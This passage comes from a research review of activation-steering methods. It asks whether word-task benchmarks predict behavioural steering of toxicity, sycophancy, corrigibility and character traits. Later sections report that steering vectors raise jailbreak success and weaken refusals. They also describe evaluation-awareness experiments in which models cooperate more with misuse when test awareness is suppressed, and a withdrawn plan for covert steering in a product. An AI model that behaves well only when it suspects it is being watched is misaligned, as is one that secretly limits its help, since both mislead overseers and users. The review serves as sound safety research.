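| Gemma instruct | Colour | 90% | 6% | 88% | 93% |
| Mistral instruct | Colour | 88% | 7% | 88% | 99% |
| Mistral instruct | Synonym | 44% | 9% | 5% | 4% |

The probe succeeded in the top five cases. It was a poor test for most of the other five, which Nadaf calls invisible to every decoder tried. Only about eight colours appear as answers, so a top-ten list can include all of them whatever the activation contains. Both probes scored close to the maximum, so the real one could not do much better than the other.

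The probe also does poorly when nearly every word has a different answer, because it has to learn each answer token from its training words. In base Gemma, the probe found no capitals, while the lens found 93%. In base Llama, the probe found 6% of past tenses and the lens found 68%. The probe's failure on synonyms in Mistral therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

The successes also need careful interpretation. If the lens was tested on the wrong version of each letter, the probe would have an advantage, because it can learn which token the program counts as correct. That could explain much of the jump from 8% to 91% in Gemma. The result for capitals in base Llama comes from only 18 test countries. It is also surprisingly high for a probe that can hardly predict a token it never saw in training, so the individual predictions are worth checking.

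### Does the logit lens predict steering or not?

Billa found that the logit lens predicts well which layers and concepts can be steered. The apparent conflict with Nadaf's results comes mostly from a difference in what the vectors were meant to do.

| | Billa | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| What the vector should produce | one fixed word, whatever the prompt | the right answer for each input word |
| Measure of success | rise in that word's probability | share of correct answers |
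| Best layers | mostly the last few | around the middle or earlier |

One of Billa's vectors pushes a model from "London" towards "Paris". It made Gemma 2 2B place Big Ben in Paris when applied at layer 22 of 26, but had no effect at the middle layer, where the answer could not be decoded with the lens.

Billa explains the link between the lens and steering with an approximation. Let $C$ stand for passing a vector through the output layer, as the logit lens does. Adding a steering vector $\mathbf{d}$ to an activation $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ then gives roughly

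$$C(\mathbf{h}_\ell + \mathbf{d}) \approx C(\mathbf{h}_\ell) + C(\mathbf{d})$$

If "Paris" has a high score in $C(\mathbf{d})$, steering should make "Paris" more likely. In three models, the target word's score in $C(\mathbf{d})$ correlated with the steering effect across concepts, with coefficients of 0.73 to 0.84. For the odd and even numbers vector, the target word ranked below 13,000th, and steering had almost no effect.

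The approximation leaves out every layer between $\ell$ and the output. This matters little when only two or three layers remain, but a vector added at layer 6 of 32 passes through another 26, which can change it greatly. An antonym vector depends on these later layers, because $C(\mathbf{d})$ is the same for every input word and so can't favour "cold" for one and "short" for another. The lens can therefore predict at which layers a vector can push the output towards a fixed word, but not at which layers it can make the model apply a rule.

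There is still disagreement about how far Billa's conclusion extends. Billa argues that vectors made by subtracting one average activation from another fail when the lens can't read the concept, even if the information is present in another form. As a general rule, this is wrong, because Nadaf made vectors the same way and they worked at early layers where the lens found almost nothing.

According to both studies, activations can contain information before the lens can read it. Billa also trained a probe, which predicted the next item in sequences such as days of the week with 91% accuracy at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B. The lens detected nothing until layer 18. Billa split the training and test data by prompt rather than by word, so the probe may have memorised some answers, but the gap between the probe and the lens is large.

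### Selecting an ability the model already has

Nadaf's view is that steering brings out abilities the model already has. The correlation with unsteered accuracy is some evidence for this, but the design of the test is stronger evidence. A researcher adds the same vector whether the prompt names France or Japan, so "Paris" and "Tokyo" have to come from the model's weights.

A high score doesn't show which ability the vector selects. A model could pass the capitalise task by applying a rule that turns "word" into "Word", or by combining two simpler behaviours: repeating the input and starting its answer with a capital letter. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for the second possibility in Gemma 2 2B.

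They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 16,384 per layer. They linked features in neighbouring layers that became active on the same tokens, then looked for groups of linked features that represented a word or a task. To steer the model from one task to another, they switched off the group for the task in the prompt and amplified the group for the new one.

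Amplifying the capitalising group on a prompt that asked for the past tense of "understand" made "Understand", "Know", "Past" and "Answer" the most likely next tokens, each with a probability of 6–7%. The edit made capitalised words likely in general, with only a slight preference for the word in the prompt. Removing the features for the verb from a prompt that asked the model to capitalise "break" had a similar effect, and the likely tokens then included "Capital", "The", "I" and "Yes". The group therefore seems to control the style of the output more than it transforms a particular word.

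Beyond these individual examples, the method worked poorly on verbs overall. Steering towards capitalising succeeded 31% of the time, and steering towards past tenses, synonyms and antonyms never did. Yet Gemma completed all of these tasks correctly when Deng and colleagues prompted it in the ordinary way, so steering failed because the groups were incomplete, not because the model lacked the ability.

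The standard capitalise test can't show whether a vector makes the model capitalise the input or just favours capital letters in whatever comes next, because the prompt contains little except the word to repeat. A vector that just favours capital letters could score highly, which may be why every method that Postmus and Abreu compared did so well on this task. A researcher could distinguish the two by adding the capitalise vector to a prompt that asks for the opposite of "hot". The model would answer "Hot" if the vector makes it capitalise the input, and "Cold" if the vector changes the style of whatever comes next.

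## Do word-task scores predict how well a method steers behaviour that matters for safety?

Few studies have tested whether a steering method that is better at turning "hot" into "cold" is also better at making a model honest or less sycophantic, or whether the layer and strength that work for words also work for behaviour. Their results are mixed. In one comparison, the method that did better on word tasks did worse at steering behaviour. Conceptors did well on words but produced incoherent text when researchers used them on character traits. Mean-centring helped with both kinds of task.

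### What changes between words and behaviour

| | Word task | Behavioural task |
|---|---|---|
| Output | usually one token | tens or hundreds of tokens |
| Marking | comparison with a known answer | a classifier, or another model acting as judge |
| Where the edit acts | usually the last token of the prompt | often every token, including each new one |
| What else has to survive | nothing that the test measures | fluency, relevance, other abilities, refusal of harmful requests |

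Damage that hardly shows in one token can ruin a long response. Suppose a steered model has a 99% chance of producing a sensible next token. It will look almost undamaged on a word task, but if the errors are independent, the chance that it writes 200 tokens without a mistake is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. A real model may recover from some mistakes, but each bad token also becomes part of the text it continues from.

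Marking is also less certain. Razdan and Balamurugan had their two judge models, Gemini and DeepSeek, score some of the same responses for how strongly they showed a trait. The scores agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 over 227 responses, but the judges sometimes disagreed about the effect of a change to the steering method. For sycophancy in Qwen2.5 1.5B, the change raised the trait by 18 points according to Gemini's scores and lowered it by 10 according to DeepSeek's, though each figure comes from only five pairs of responses. Judges can agree on which responses are very sycophantic and still disagree about a small difference between two similar edits.

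### Function vectors against in-context vectors

Brumley and colleagues ran the most direct early test. They compared two methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, using four word tasks (antonyms, synonyms, capitalising and capital cities) and two behavioural tasks (detoxification and sentiment transfer). In detoxification, the model receives a toxic sentence and should respond without toxicity. In sentiment transfer, it receives a negative review and should write something positive. They also ran detoxification on the base version of Llama 2 7B.

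One method was the function vector, built from 20 attention heads and added at layer 11 of 32. The other was the in-context vector, which comes from pairs of contrasting texts and doesn't require finding the parts of the model that do the task. For antonyms, one text in a pair gives "cold" as the answer to "hot", and the other gives a few random words. For detoxification, one text is a toxic sentence and the other is a polite rewrite by GPT-4. The researcher subtracts the activations for the unwanted text from those for the wanted one, takes the main direction of these differences over all the pairs, and adds the resulting vector to the residual stream at every layer and token.

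Function vectors scored higher than in-context vectors on all four word tasks, whether the prompts were bare words, examples with shuffled labels or natural sentences. On capitalising, for example, the better version of the in-context vector reached 66.5%, about 31 points below the function vector. But in-context vectors did better on both behaviours, and function vectors made the responses to negative reviews less positive than they were without steering.

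An appendix gives figures for the behavioural tasks, but its in-context vectors come from a format that badly damages the model's writing. Entropy here measures how varied the wording is, so it falls when a text repeats itself.

| | No steering | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses not marked toxic | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Entropy on that task | 3.49 | 3.06 | 2.74 |
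| Responses marked positive | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |
| Entropy on that task | 3.52 | 3.45 | 2.37 |

The in-context scores overstate the quality of the steered text. One response only repeated the label "A:", which contains nothing for a toxicity classifier to flag. Brumley and colleagues therefore excluded responses with an entropy of 2.0 or less, then ignored any vector with fewer than 60% of its responses remaining. The 86.5% score may therefore leave out many failures. Their main comparison used a gentler format, which made the text much more fluent but the steering somewhat weaker. In-context vectors still performed better than the alternatives.

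The function vector's toxicity score is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 33 points, so it is weak evidence that function vectors generally make responses more toxic.

Brumley and colleagues didn't tune the two methods equally. They searched for the best strength and number of examples for each in-context vector, but used fixed settings for function vectors because changing their strength had made the text incoherent. Function vectors did better on the word tasks even without tuning, which makes that result more convincing, but the lack of tuning may partly explain why they did worse on behaviour.

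#### The best layer was different too

Moving the function vector from layer 11 to the middle of the model improved its average behavioural score by about 10%, and adding it at two middle layers improved the score by up to 21%. All of these changes lowered accuracy on the word tasks. Adding the vector at more than two layers started to degrade the generated text.

In this model, the methods ranked differently on word tasks and on behaviour, and the best layer to steer also differed. A researcher who chose the layer with a word-task sweep would therefore have underestimated how well function vectors steer behaviour.

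#### Why function vectors may do badly on behaviour

Function vectors worked best on tasks where the 20 chosen attention heads had a large combined effect on the right answer. This was true of capital cities, but the effect was small for detoxification. Brumley and colleagues suggest that a few heads can carry a precise rule but a broad behaviour depends on more of the model.

The failure may also come from how researchers choose the heads. They look for heads that make the right answer more likely, which is sensible when the answer is a single word such as "Paris". But a polite rewrite of an insult has no single right first word. It might start with "I" or "The", and the heads that make "The" more likely may have little to do with politeness. If this is why function vectors failed, a way of choosing heads that doesn't need a known answer might work better.

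The study compares two methods on two behaviours, both less subtle than honesty, in essentially one model. It shows that the methods' ranking can reverse, but not how often it does.

### Does a method have to work on words first?

A method can do poorly on word tasks and still steer behaviour, so these tasks are unreliable even for screening. In-context vectors changed sentiment strongly, although they were the weaker method on Brumley and colleagues' word tasks. Xiong and colleagues also found that in-context vectors hardly improved French translation or plurals in newer models.

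This makes sense, because a behavioural task can require less of the vector. An antonym vector works only if later layers combine it with the input word, whereas a vector for positive sentiment can push every response in the same direction. In one of Brumley and colleagues' examples, the steered model answered an angry review of a car rental firm with praise for its deals and friendly staff. Making cheerful words more likely would be enough to produce that answer, but it wouldn't help the model produce antonyms.

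Some behaviours depend more on the input than sentiment does. Flattering a user requires inferring what the user believes, and being truthful requires the relevant facts. Word tasks might predict success on these behaviours better than on sentiment, because word tasks also require the vector to work together with the content of the prompt. None of the comparisons here tests this.

### Conceptors on character traits

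Razdan and Balamurugan tested conceptors on word tasks and on traits in the same three models (Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). On the word tasks, the conceptor matched or beat the layer average in most comparisons, but the scoring rule was lenient and the conceptor had more settings to tune.

They then used conceptors on seven traits: sycophancy, hallucination, evil, impoliteness, optimism, apathy and humour. For each trait, the models answered 20 questions twice under eight conditions, with each answer limited to 200 tokens. Two conditions multiplied the activations by the conceptor, at strengths of 1 and 2. This form of conceptor steering had done well on the word tasks.

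Steering failed completely. The average coherence score from Gemini was 0.0 out of 100 for every trait, in every model, at both strengths. Without steering, the averages for the same traits ranged from 73 to 92. The flaws in the scoring instructions could not explain 42 averages of zero.

Conceptors might still be able to steer behaviour, because the word and trait experiments used different settings and edited different tokens. In the word tasks, Razdan and Balamurugan edited only the last token and searched over layers, apertures and strengths. For traits, they edited every token and did not retune the conceptor.

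Editing every token may have caused the damage. An edit at only the final colon, as with task vectors, leaves the word "France" intact at its own position. A conceptor that edits every position also strips "France" of most of what distinguishes it from other words, so the model has no undamaged copy of the prompt to draw on. A conceptor applied only to the newest token, with tuned settings, would be a fairer test.

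#### Which part of the edit does the work?

The same study included another form of conceptor steering, which is meant to suppress a trait. It removes some of what the conceptor keeps:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{m} + \beta(I - C)(\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{m})$$

Here $\mathbf{m}$ is the average activation when the model shows the trait. At a strength of 2, the text stayed about as coherent as before. At 3.9, coherence fell to 8–31 in Qwen 1.5B and Llama, and to 60–76 in Qwen 7B.

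If this edit changes a model's behaviour, it is natural to give the conceptor the credit. To check, Razdan and Balamurugan made a control edit that leaves out the matrix $C$ but keeps everything else:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{m} + \beta(\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{m})$$

In one dimension, suppose that the average is 10, the current activation is 12 and $\beta$ is 2. The control moves the activation to 14. If the conceptor keeps 5% of this direction, the full edit moves it to $10 + 2 \times 0.95 \times 2 = 13.8$. Both edits push the activation away from the average, and the matrix makes the push slightly smaller. On activations from new questions, the matrix's contribution was 0.09% to 7.8% of the size of the control's change.

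They compared the two edits on sycophancy, hallucination, optimism and apathy, with up to 1,024 tokens per response. The matrix changed the wording in 285 of 480 pairs of responses but made no consistent difference to the traits. Average differences ranged from −4.75 to 5.25 points on the 100-point scale, and all 12 confidence intervals included zero.

Some of those intervals are wide. The one for sycophancy in Qwen 7B runs from a reduction of 13 points to an increase of 2, so the matrix may have a useful effect that the test was too small to confirm. The result also applies only to an aperture of 0.05. At 0.2, the matrix would account for up to 55% of the size of the control's change, but Razdan and Balamurugan generated no text at that setting.

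The control would also be useful on word tasks. Conceptors beat plain addition by a wide margin on GPT-J, but the two methods differ in more than the matrix, so we can't tell from the scores which difference explains the gap.

### Mean-centring worked on both

The best evidence that an improvement can carry over from word tasks to behaviour that matters for safety comes from Jorgensen and colleagues. Before testing mean-centring on words, they used it to make GPT-2 Small, a very small 2019 model, less toxic. They derived the steering vector from loving messages written by GPT-3.5. The model received the first half of a toxic comment and continued it. One classifier then scored the continuations for toxicity and another for positive sentiment.

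The centred vector did better on both scores than the uncentred vector from the same messages. It also did better than a vector made by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". A centred vector from ordinary non-toxic comments reduced toxicity without making the text much more cheerful, so the choice of examples gave some control over the side effects.

In another test, GPT-2 Small continued fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. Steering with a centred vector made words from the target genre more common and words from the original genre less common. The test compared this with an unsteered model, so it doesn't show how much centring helped. Jorgensen and colleagues also looked for the words closest to each vector in the larger GPT-2 XL, and the results suggest that centring mattered. For fantasy, the centred vector gave "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical". The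 uncentred vectors gave the same top five words for all three genres, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive".

That list helps explain why this improvement carried over. The offset is present whether the examples are stories or country-capital pairs, so removing it fixes a problem that both kinds of task share. Function vectors do better on word tasks because their attention heads are chosen using a known answer, which behavioural tasks lack. Whether an improvement carries over from one kind of task to the other may therefore depend on what causes it.

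The evidence is still limited because the behavioural tests used a far smaller model than GPT-J, which the word tests used, and because toxicity and genre are both closely tied to word choice. A method could do well on toxicity and genre and still fail to make a model more truthful.

### Steering compared with simply asking

Steering has to compete with easier ways to control a model. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared it with prompting and with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. It tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer.

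A language model judged each response on whether it contained the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$), with 0, 1 or 2 points for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

A response with 1 point for the concept and 2 for each of the others scores 1.5. A zero on any of them makes the overall score zero, so a method can't score well just by filling the text with mentions of bridges. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

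| Method | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering vector trained on examples | 0.543 |
| Difference of mean activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.165 |

Prompting beat every steering method on average. Its score rose from about 0.7 in the smaller model to about 1.07 in the larger one, while the best steering method improved little or not at all. Stronger steering always made the model worse at following instructions.

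The fourth method in the table, difference of means, is similar to the one Nadaf used on word tasks. In Gemma 2 9B, Nadaf's vectors produced at least 87% accuracy on antonyms, past tenses, plurals and Spanish translation, and the best layer averaged about 21. At layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of that model, difference of means scored 0.322 in Wu and colleagues' test, compared with 1.075 for prompting. The vectors came from different kinds of text and the scales aren't comparable. Still, a method that nearly matches worked examples on single words can fall far behind prompting on longer text.

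The comparison is somewhat unfair to steering. Wu and colleagues used layers that already had sparse autoencoders and did not search for the best layers. Many of their concepts are also narrow topics, which are easy to ask for in a prompt. Steering might be more useful when a prompt doesn't work, for instance because a user is trying to override it.

Their results also show that a method can detect a concept in the activations well but steer with it poorly. A linear probe detected whether a text contained a concept almost as well as the best method, scoring 0.940, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Used as a steering vector, the same probe scored only 0.098 out of 2.

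### An average can hide reversals

A method that works on average may still make many responses worse. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual questions in 40 datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Each question had two possible answers, one showing the target behaviour. They made vectors using Contrastive Activation Addition, averaging the activations for the answers that showed the behaviour and subtracting the average for those that didn't.

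On several datasets, steering moved the model's preference for the target answer the wrong way for almost half of the questions.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same problem in Llama 2 on 36 datasets. Steering had the wrong effect on about a third of all questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets, yet the average effect was positive. For example, if steering raises the preference by 3 for two thirds of the questions and lowers it by 1 for the rest, the average rises by about 1.7 even though steering fails on a third of the questions.

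Part of the problem is that the vectors pick up the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues balanced the training data so that the target answer was "A" as often as "B", but the models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other, and the easier letter depended on the dataset. Testing a vector on such questions may partly measure how well it steers towards a letter.

The vectors also worked less well, on average, when Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. That is unfortunate, because people usually steer a model to make it do something it doesn't normally do.

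Braun and colleagues found a way to predict which behaviours are easy to steer. For each training question, they subtracted the activation for one answer from the activation for the other. Steering worked better when these differences pointed in similar directions, and also when the activations for the two kinds of answer were clearly separated along the steering vector. Both checks use activations that the researcher already has from making the vector. Because they concern the behaviour itself, they are a more direct guide than the method's score on antonyms.

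How well a vector steers also depends on the examples used to make it. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) changed only the safety dataset used to make a refusal vector, and the share of prompts it could flip in Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 67% to 96%. A word-task ranking doesn't measure this variation because it always uses clean pairs such as "hot" and "cold".

#### Multiple choice does not predict free text

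Even two tests of the same behaviour can give conflicting results. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat to be more corrigible, meaning more willing to let people change it. They then asked whether it would authorise a change that made its tone more formal. The steered model agreed when the prompt offered two answers to choose from, but when they asked the same question without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

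This is only one example, but it suggests that a model's choice of a single token is weak evidence of what it will write at length. An antonym test is even less like writing corrigible text, because the task differs as well as the format.

Judging steering by the generated text can also lead to the opposite mistake, missing most of its effect. Pres and colleagues steered a model to be short-sighted and asked it to choose between a car now and a better one next year. It chose to wait, so steering seemed to have failed. But the word that led to this choice and the word "immediate" each had a probability of 39%, so the model could easily have chosen the car now with another random seed.

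Pres and colleagues therefore recommend testing in free text, accounting for the model's probabilities, using measures that allow comparison between behaviours, and comparing results with an unsteered baseline. Word tasks can meet all of these recommendations except testing in free text. When they applied their measure, several vectors looked weaker than earlier work had suggested. The corrigibility vector, for example, did not make corrigible answers more likely.

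### Side effects on safety

A steering vector can also weaken a model's safeguards. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three models with vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, none of which was meant to affect refusals. They then sent the models harmful requests, most of them with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). The table shows how often the models gave an unsafe answer.

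| Model | No steering | With steering | Worst case with steering | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 63.5% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 59.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 51.2% | 2.3% |

Steering raised the average rate in all three models. In Llama, the rate for the worst combination of vector and attack rose from 4.7% without steering to 51.2% with it. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports similar effects, which grew with model size, and also reports that steered models refused more harmless requests.

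The repair in the last column removes one direction from the steering vector. If $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is a direction of length 1 that interferes with refusal, the repaired vector is

$$\mathbf{v}^* = \mathbf{v} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Li and Kasneci train $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ to be the direction whose removal best restores refusals, while requiring that the steering vector keep its intended effect and not make the model refuse harmless requests. Removing a refusal direction known from earlier work helped much less, leaving the rates at 33.6%, 18.8% and 10.8%. The trained repair brought the average below the unsteered level in both Qwen models and close to it in Llama. Much of the harm therefore seems removable without losing the intended effect, at least for these three behaviours, which Li and Kasneci chose because they are among the easiest to steer.

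The standard word tasks would never have revealed the problem, because they contain nothing that a model should refuse. A vector could score 100% on capital cities and still make the model much easier to misuse. Newer evaluations measure such effects directly. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes 15 measures that cover the intended effect as well as language quality, general abilities and safety. It calculates each side effect by subtracting the steered model's score from the unsteered model's score on the same prompts.

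### How developers use steering in safety tests

Anthropic has used steering to study whether its models behave well only because they suspect a test. Before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found internal features that were active during evaluations and steered the model along them, according to *Tim Hua's Shortform*.

Anthropic repeated this kind of experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. Suppressing the model's representations of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse but had little effect on most other measures, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. This could mean the model behaves worse when it thinks a situation is real. But suspicion may also help it recognise misuse, in which case the steering removed a useful skill along with the awareness of being tested.

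The results for Claude Mythos Preview were similar. Steering against test awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's report. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 did without it.

These conclusions depend on the vector doing what its name suggests. The news site gentic.news reports that a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Opus 4.6 method on a scenario in which a model can resort to blackmail, and that control vectors changed the model's behaviour as much as the vectors designed to affect test awareness. If this second-hand account is right, some of the effect may come from disturbing the model rather than from changing its test awareness. Shih and colleagues similarly found that, on a word task, a translation vector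 helped Qwen with past tenses at least as much as the past-tense vector did.

In June 2026, Anthropic also announced a plan to use steering in a product. Claude Fable 5 would limit its help with developing frontier AI models, without telling the user, through methods that included steering vectors. Mowshowitz describes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* how the company dropped the hidden approach within 48 hours after strong criticism. Side effects would matter a great deal in such a system because users would not know that steering had caused them.

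### What word tasks are still good for

Behavioural tests take a lot of compute, so researchers often run fewer than they would like. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) steered models with up to 32 billion parameters at many layers, but had a judge score the responses for only 113 of 310 combinations of model and layer. A word task takes little enough compute to run at every layer and to repeat whenever the code changes.

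Word tasks are particularly good at revealing bugs. Suppose a program adds the vector to the wrong token or with the wrong sign. Accuracy on antonyms then stays near zero when it should be above 50%, so the researcher knows something is wrong. On a trait such as sycophancy, the same bug might produce no visible change. That would look like an ordinary result, because Tan and colleagues found many behaviours that hardly respond to steering even when the code works.

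Word tasks also make it easier to study how a method works, because every input has a known answer. Some of what researchers learn this way may apply to steering behaviour, as it did with mean-centring.

However, a word task tests only the code that it runs. If the task edits the activations at one token and stops after generating the next, it won't reveal a mistake in how the program steers the other 200 tokens of a response.
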